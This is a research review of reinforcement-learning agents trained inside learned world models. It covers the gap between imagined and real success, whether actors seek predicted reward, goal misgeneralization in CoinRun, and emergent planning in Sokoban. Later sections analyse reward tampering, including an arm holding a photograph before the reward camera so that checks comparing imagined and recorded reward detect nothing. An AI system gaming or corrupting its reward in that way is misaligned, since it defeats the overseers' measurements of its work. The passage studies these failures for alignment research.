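Several teams have compared policies' success in a world model with their real success, using policies that were not trained in the model. In *PlayWorld* (2026), the two success rates had a correlation of 0.88 across policies, with 20 real and 50 imagined attempts per policy. The correlation can be high even when imagined and real success rates differ greatly, since a model that added 20 percentage points to every policy's success rate would have a correlation of 1. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found an upward shift of this kind. Three policies made more progress on their tasks in both of the tested world models than on the real robot, where each policy had only five attempts per task.

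*DreamTrue* (2026) measured the shift against a physics simulator instead of a real robot. People judged from generated videos whether 240 attempts had succeeded. For the baseline model, the line that best fitted the results was

$$\text{imagined success} = 0.919 \times \text{simulated success} + 0.087$$

A policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed 8.7 percent of the time, because the model showed failed grasps as successful. DreamTrue's own model, trained to follow actions more faithfully, reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points and removed nearly all of this upward shift.

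If a policy with a true success rate of 5 percent were trained with GRPO in a model like the baseline, the formula gives an imagined success rate of 13.3 percent, so at least three in five rewarded attempts would be false successes. Training could still work if the movements in those false successes resembled the ones that really succeed, for example by bringing the gripper close to the object. Something like this may explain how the eggplant policies improved in an imperfect model, though nobody has checked.

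These gaps existed before any policy had trained against the model. Comparing imagined and real success before and after reinforcement learning, for a policy like the one from Sharma and colleagues, would show whether training widens the gaps.

### Successes are easier to publish

A team whose policy collapses usually changes the settings and tries again, and the published paper describes the version that worked. If Kieto had given only the final win rate in the ten-hero game, readers would not have known of any collapse. The successes above therefore show that training in imagination can work on hard tasks, but not how often it fails during development.

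*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) is less exposed to this problem because it compares seven world models under one procedure. It trained policies inside each model on two simulated tasks with a two-armed robot, using three kinds of reward. Every resulting policy did better in the physics simulator than the imitation policy it started from. The best results rose from 44 to 75 percent on one task and from 55 to 71 percent on the other. On a real robot, policies trained in two of the models completed an average of 25 and 30 percent of a bottle-lifting task, up from 10 percent before this training.

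Policies trained directly in the physics simulator still did better than those trained in the learned models. The remaining difference may come partly from exploitation of model errors and partly from real improvements that the models failed to reward, but the success rates are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

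## Whether the actor comes to seek predicted reward

Success rates show what a policy achieves in situations like those it trained for. They don't show what it would do where predicted and real reward come apart. Suppose a robot arm earns a reward of 1 for each ball it drops into a bin. In every recording the arm's shadow fell across the bin at that moment, so the reward predictor gives a high score to the shadow even when no ball drops. After training in imagination the arm fills the bin, and three descriptions of its policy fit:

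- The actor seeks predicted reward. If casting a shadow were easier than moving a ball, it would cast the shadow.
- The actor seeks the real outcome that earned reward in the data. It would go on moving balls if someone moved the lamp, and the shadow with it.
- The actor has habits that training reinforced, without any aim. It would go on reaching and letting go after someone took the balls away.

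Here, seeking something means only that the behaviour adjusts when the thing moves. As long as balls, shadow and movement occur together, all three descriptions predict the same behaviour. Telling the descriptions apart requires evidence from situations where their predictions differ, or from how the agent works.

### Training on predictions alone

The actor might come to seek predicted reward because that is almost all it is trained on. Hafner and colleagues train Dreamer 2's actor on predicted reward and a bonus for randomness. They also use a critic, but it only estimates the sum of future predicted rewards.

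The pathwise gradient updates the actor's weights using the predictor's slopes. For a one-step example, let the real reward for torque $a$ at lean $s$ be $-(a - 0.5s)^2$, while the predictor has learned $-(a - 0.3s)^2$. An actor $a = \theta s$ then settles at $\theta = 0.3$, unaffected by the real optimum of 0.5. REINFORCE would reach the same $\theta$ using the predicted rewards, and a planner with this predictor would also choose $0.3s$. Over the states that training covers, a fully trained actor therefore acts like a stored table of the planner's answers, and its behavior there can't be distinguished from the planner's.

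The actor and the reward predictor also read the same latent state, so if the encoder gives nearly the same code to a shadow and a ball, neither network can treat them differently. Dreamer 4 ties the two networks more closely. Before imagination training, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* fits the policy and the reward predictor as two small networks on one internal vector, trained to predict both the recorded actions and rewards several steps ahead. The paper then freezes the large network that produces this vector, so the policy can improve in imagination only by changing how it uses features that already help to predict reward.

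All this shows that predicted reward shaped the actor, but not that the actor seeks it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) illustrates the difference with evolution. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness, but people mostly care about things that used to go along with it, such as food and love, rather than having as many descendants as possible.

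There are two good objections to the predicted-reward description. The first is that the actor does not use the reward predictor when it acts. Dreamer chooses an action with its encoder, sequence model and actor, so deleting the reward predictor at that point would not change the action.

Real data also keep correcting the predictor. Once the arm has cast its shadow without dropping a ball, the predicted reward for the shadow falls. Over a long run, the movements that stay reinforced are mostly those that earn real reward, which is the best argument that the actor ends up seeking real outcomes. This argument doesn't apply to Dreamer 4, which collects no new data. If its reward predictor overrated some states, the error lasted throughout imagination training, and only the behavioural prior discouraged the policy from seeking them.

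### Editing the reward predictor after training

We can distinguish an actor from a planner by training a walker to move forward, freezing all its networks, and replacing the reward predictor with one that gives 1 per step for walking backward and 0 for walking forward. The actor would keep walking forward. A planner like PlaNet, which scores plans by predicted reward alone, would begin to walk backward at its next decision, provided its model can predict backward steps.

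The result of the actor's half of this experiment is predictable without running it, because the predictor is not an input to the actor. Editing the predictor changes the actor's behaviour only after the actor trains further in imagination with it. That retraining might be quick, since Georgiev and colleagues trained new actors inside a frozen world model in under ten minutes each.

Many planners fall between these two cases because they also use a critic, which the edit leaves unchanged. Suppose a planner looks three steps ahead with a discount of 0.99. Its old critic gives 100 to a walker in full forward stride and 95 to one that has started to step back. The scores of the two plans are:

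| Plan | Edited rewards over three steps | Discounted critic value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Backward | 3.0 | 92.2 | 95.1 |

This planner keeps walking forward even though it uses the edited reward predictor at every step. It would turn around only if the critic's two values differed by less than about 3.1. It maximizes predicted reward over the next three steps plus the critic's value for later steps, which was learned from earlier reward predictions.

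The edit rules out the most literal version of the predicted-reward description, in which the actor pursues whatever the predictor currently scores highly. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which the actor has learned the predictor's scoring as it stood at the end of training and applies it in new situations. Editing the predictor can't test this version, because the edit wouldn't change what the actor has learned.

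### Changing the reward in the environment

The closest published experiment changes the environment and lets the agent find out. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, improved a test called Local Change Adaptation, which borrows from studies of rodents and people. The environment has two places where an episode can end:

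1. In the first phase, reaching place T1 earns 4 and reaching T2 earns 2. The agent starts anywhere and learns to head for T1 from most positions.
2. In the second phase, T1 earns only 1. The agent now starts inside a zone around T1 that it can't leave without ending the episode, so its new experience comes only from there.
3. The experimenters then test it from all over the environment, where the best policy now mostly heads for T2.

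An agent that only repeats what it learned will still go to T1. To switch, it has to combine the new information about T1 with what it already knows about the rest of the environment, without going there again.

Wan and colleagues first compared agents in a small grid world. The three that learned models did about equally well in the first phase. One used its model to update the values of randomly chosen states, and it switched to T2. Another updated only the value of its current state, and it failed to switch. It used its model to look one step ahead at every decision, but the values it had for the next states were out of date. The third also failed, because its model predicted two steps ahead assuming the agent would keep behaving as it had before.

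The comparison also included Sarsa(λ), a model-free algorithm, which kept going to T1 and collected the reduced reward of 1. The two agents that failed to switch did worse because they mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing.

Wan and colleagues tested Dreamer 2 and PlaNet on a two-link arm that is controlled from camera images alone and can move its tip to either of two targets. Both adapted poorly, even though Dreamer's imagined rollouts start from recorded states in many parts of the environment, much like the random updates of the agent that succeeded.

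PlaNet has no policy network or critic that could be out of date, so its failure must come from the learned model or the search. Because Dreamer 2 uses the same kind of model, the experiment can't show that the actor caused Dreamer 2's failure.

Old recordings are a likely cause. After the change, the dataset still contains many episodes in which T1 earned 4, and the reward predictor goes on learning from them. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes deleting old recordings that lie close to new ones and keeping the rest. With this modification, PlaNet and Dreamer 2 did adapt. So once the reward predictor had changed, training in imagination could pass the change on to an actor that had not revisited most of the environment.

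Search does not guarantee adaptation either. *The LoCA Regret* (2020), which introduced the test, applied it to MuZero, an agent that searches a learned model using a value function. On a simple car-on-a-hill task, MuZero adapted much better than Sarsa(λ) but still fell well short of ideal. Wan and colleagues suspect this is partly because MuZero updates its values only along the episodes it has played, which leaves it in the same position as the planner with an old critic.

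These experiments change the real reward, so the reward predictor has to learn the new value from data before the actor can respond to it. The total delay therefore includes both the time the predictor takes to change and the time the actor takes to follow it. Editing the predictor directly would isolate the actor's delay.

### A latent state that reward did not shape

The shared latent state would favour the predicted-reward description most if reward had determined what the state contains. Hafner and colleagues tested this in their Atari ablations. Normally, the reward predictor's errors help to train the encoder and the dynamics. In one variant, the researchers blocked these gradients. The predictor still learned to read reward from the latent state, but it could no longer influence what the state represented. Another variant blocked the gradients from image reconstruction instead:

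| Gradients kept out of the latent state | Games better | Games worse | Games tied | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 1.64 |
| Reward | 15 | 22 | 18 | 1.68 |
| Image | 3 | 51 | 1 | 0.04 |

Blocking the reward gradients changed most scores only slightly. The average score over games fell from 11.33 to 6.18, but a few games in which the human tester played badly dominate that average. The average capped at the human record fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. Hafner and colleagues suggest that a latent state not fitted to past rewards may generalize better to new situations.

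Dreamer 2's actor can thus play well from a description of the scene that was learned without reward. This gives modest support to the idea that actors learn about objects and events in the game. The support is only modest because the actor in the ablation still learned from predicted reward, and a network that reads the positions of balls can learn to seek wrongly predicted reward as well as one that reads a reward code. The result is also weak evidence about MuZero, whose model learns only from quantities tied to the task, such as rewards and values, and does not reconstruct images.

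### An actor that ran past its critic's peak

Langosco and colleagues came closer to separating the three descriptions, though their agents had no world model. They trained the agents with PPO on *CoinRun*, a game in which a character runs rightward past obstacles and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The coin was always beside a wall at the right end of the level during training, but it could be anywhere in the tests.

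The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the reward it trained on.

They then examined the critic, which helps to train a PPO actor much as it does in Dreamer. Over 950 images, it gave much higher values to the end of the level than to other places, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Since the actor also ran to the end, it might have been pursuing what the critic valued. To check, the researchers made the end wall permeable, so that each possibility led to a different place:

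| What the actor might follow | What it would do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | Stop at the coin, wherever it lies | Usually ran past it |
| The critic's highest value | Stay at the wall or come back to it | Never in 114 cases |
| Movement to the right | Run on through the wall | In all 114 cases |

An actor does not necessarily learn to seek the states its critic values most, even when training has made the two agree everywhere the agent has been. In one case, the critic's value peaked just before a wall, but the actor kept going past that point.

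It is uncertain how far this carries over to actors trained in imagination. A PPO actor learns from real rewards as well as from its critic, while Dreamer's actor relies entirely on learned predictions, and the pathwise gradient also gives it the slopes of those predictions. Dreamer's actor should therefore match its critic more closely in the states it has trained on. But the region behind the wall is new to both kinds of agent, and no update has determined what the actor does there.

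It is harder to tell whether running right is a habit or a goal. Langosco and colleagues treat it as a goal because the agent overcame varied obstacles on the way. They also give a formal test of whether a trajectory looks more like that of an agent pursuing some reward function or that of a device following a fixed rule. In a grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent when it walked to where its goal had been during training. For a policy that had memorized one route and behaved randomly elsewhere, the probability was 0.07.

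The same test could include both the reward predictor and the true reward as candidate reward functions and compare how well each explains an imagination-trained actor's behavior. But the trajectories would have to pass through states where the two rewards differ, and Langosco and colleagues warn that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the *CoinRun* result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level could then find coins anywhere. So an actor can learn to pursue the object itself if its training includes enough cases where the object appears without the features that usually accompany it.

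Training in imagination multiplies the number of training steps, but it doesn't by itself produce levels with the coin in the middle, because the rollouts start from recorded levels and the world model fitted to those levels has no such examples. The reward predictor's training data is ambiguous in the same way, since being next to the wall predicts the reward as well as touching the coin does. If the predictor learns to rely on the wall, an actor that follows it perfectly will ignore the coin. The actor may then seem to have a habit or a misplaced goal when it is accurately following the predictor's mistake, and only measuring the predictor's scores in the new levels could distinguish these explanations.

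### Plans inside a trained network

An actor that doesn't consult the reward predictor isn't necessarily limited to stored responses, because a network can learn to look ahead inside its own computation. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of lookahead in an agent that plays *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent has no explicit world model, but its recurrent network runs three rounds of computation before each move.

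Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the network's activations to predict, for every square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Both depend on what the agent does much later. These probes did far better than probes trained only on the board, and the decoded directions formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plans predicted its later actions more accurately.

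A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so they also intervened. They built levels with a short and a long solution, and added the probes' own vectors to the activations to mark the short route as unused and point the agent to the long one. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent took the long route, with vectors from random probes for comparison:

| Layer of the network | Agent's own route: trained probe | Agent's own route: random probe | Route of a box: trained probe | Route of a box: random probe |
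|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The decoded plans therefore help cause the behaviour. Describing this agent only in terms of habits would leave out how it chooses its moves.

The finding doesn't transfer directly to Dreamer. The *Sokoban* agent's whole recurrent network learned from reward, so training could build a search into it. In Dreamer 2, the actor's gradients don't reach the world model, so planning would have to develop in the actor's own feedforward layers, which have about a million weights. A feedforward design may not rule this out, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a feedforward *Sokoban* agent. They leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment learns to plan.

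The experiment also doesn't show what the plans are for. Bush and colleagues decoded squares and boxes, which are real features of the puzzle, but they had chosen to look for those features. An agent that plans must also have some way to judge which plan is better. In an actor trained in imagination, researchers could compare that internal judgement with the reward predictor's output. A match in states outside the training data would be strong evidence for describing the actor as seeking predicted reward.

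### When the recorded reward is wrong

The argument that data correct the reward predictor holds only if the recorded rewards are right. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses agents whose actions can interfere with the process that produces their reward. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function, such as rewriting the program that calculates the reward, from tampering with its input, such as feeding that program false information about the world.

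Input tampering is their name for a problem that Ring and Orseau described in 2011. In the thought experiment, an agent has a delusion box, which lets it replace its observations with any others. An agent that maximizes the reward it receives has reason to use the box to produce the most rewarding observations instead of doing its task.

Everitt and colleagues work out when such an incentive exists by drawing a diagram whose arrows show what causes what. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. Interfering with something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from the agent's actions to its reward, and even then the incentive may not exist.

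When an actor trains in imagination, the diagram has different implications for the two kinds of tampering. An imagined action changes the latent state, which is the reward predictor's input, so there is a path from the action to the predicted reward through that input. The actor can therefore learn to bring about latent states for which the predicted reward is wrong. Something similar happened in Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* model, where imagined fireballs vanished, though that model predicted deaths rather than rewards.

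The predictor's weights stay fixed while the actor trains, so the actor's updates never reinforce attempts to alter them. Everitt and colleagues discuss a deliberate version of this protection, in which an agent judges future outcomes by its current reward function.

Freezing the predictor gives no protection against tampering in the real environment. Suppose a program calculates the arm's reward from a camera above the bin, and the arm holds a photograph of a falling ball in front of the lens. Compare this with the shadow:

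| Movement | Predicted reward | Recorded reward | Balls in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow over the bin, before correction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Photograph in front of the camera | 1 | 1 | 0 |

New data correct the prediction about the shadow and confirm the one about the photograph. In the second row, the reward predictor is accurate and the return gap is zero, so no exploitation has taken place by the definition used for world models. Measurements and remedies that compare imagined with recorded reward would detect nothing wrong.

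Training in imagination might also make such a trick easier to find. An agent that learns only from its own trials has to discover the photograph trick by accident. A world model could learn from separate recordings that an object in front of the lens changes the image and that certain images come with reward. Imagined rollouts could then combine the two before the arm had ever tried the trick. This is a conjecture, and it depends on the world model generalizing well.

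Hibbard suggested in 2012 that an agent's objective should refer to the state of the world as its model infers it, so that the agent gains nothing from false observations. Dreamer's reward predictor similarly takes a latent state as input instead of an image, but it learns its scores from recorded rewards. Even if the latent state encodes that the arm is holding up a photograph, the predictor will learn from the recordings to score that state highly.

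Everitt and colleagues model only agents that learn while deployed, and leave training on fixed datasets for later work. They analyse what the training objective favours, and set aside what a trained network pursues. Their argument is about a capable optimizer of imagined return, so it applies to an actor only to the extent that training has brought the actor close to one.

### Experiments that nobody seems to have published

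No published study appears to have swapped the reward predictor inside one frozen world model and compared how a planner, a planner with a critic, and an actor respond. The actor's immediate response is predictable, so it would be more useful to measure how many imagined updates it needs to adapt, and whether its behaviour also changes in states that the new rollouts never reach. If its behaviour changed only in the retrained states, that would suggest the actor had learned a collection of separate habits.

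A sharper experiment would train the world model, including its reward predictor, on recordings of a whole building, but keep the actor's rollouts in one half. The other half would contain a real reward and, in a different place, an object that the predictor overrates. When the actor first entered that half, it might go to the overrated object, go to the real reward, or carry on with its usual movements. The world model's dynamics would have to be accurate there. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that a wrong reward function can reproduce any reversal that wrong dynamics cause, so if the dynamics might also be wrong, behaviour alone wouldn't show which of the two had misled the actor.

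No one has run interventions like those of Bush and colleagues on a Dreamer actor either. A probe alone would be weak evidence that the actor uses predicted reward. The actor takes as input the same latent state from which the predictor calculates reward, so predicted reward should be easy to decode whether or not the actor uses it. An experimenter would have to change only the part of the actor's activations that tracks predicted reward and see whether the actions change accordingly.

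The missing experiment on tampering would put a Dreamer-style agent in an environment where it can corrupt its own recorded reward, and would separately measure how much of the task it completes. This could show whether the agent discovers the corruption in imagination before trying it, and how long the behaviour lasts after the experimenters close the loophole and the recorded reward is accurate again.
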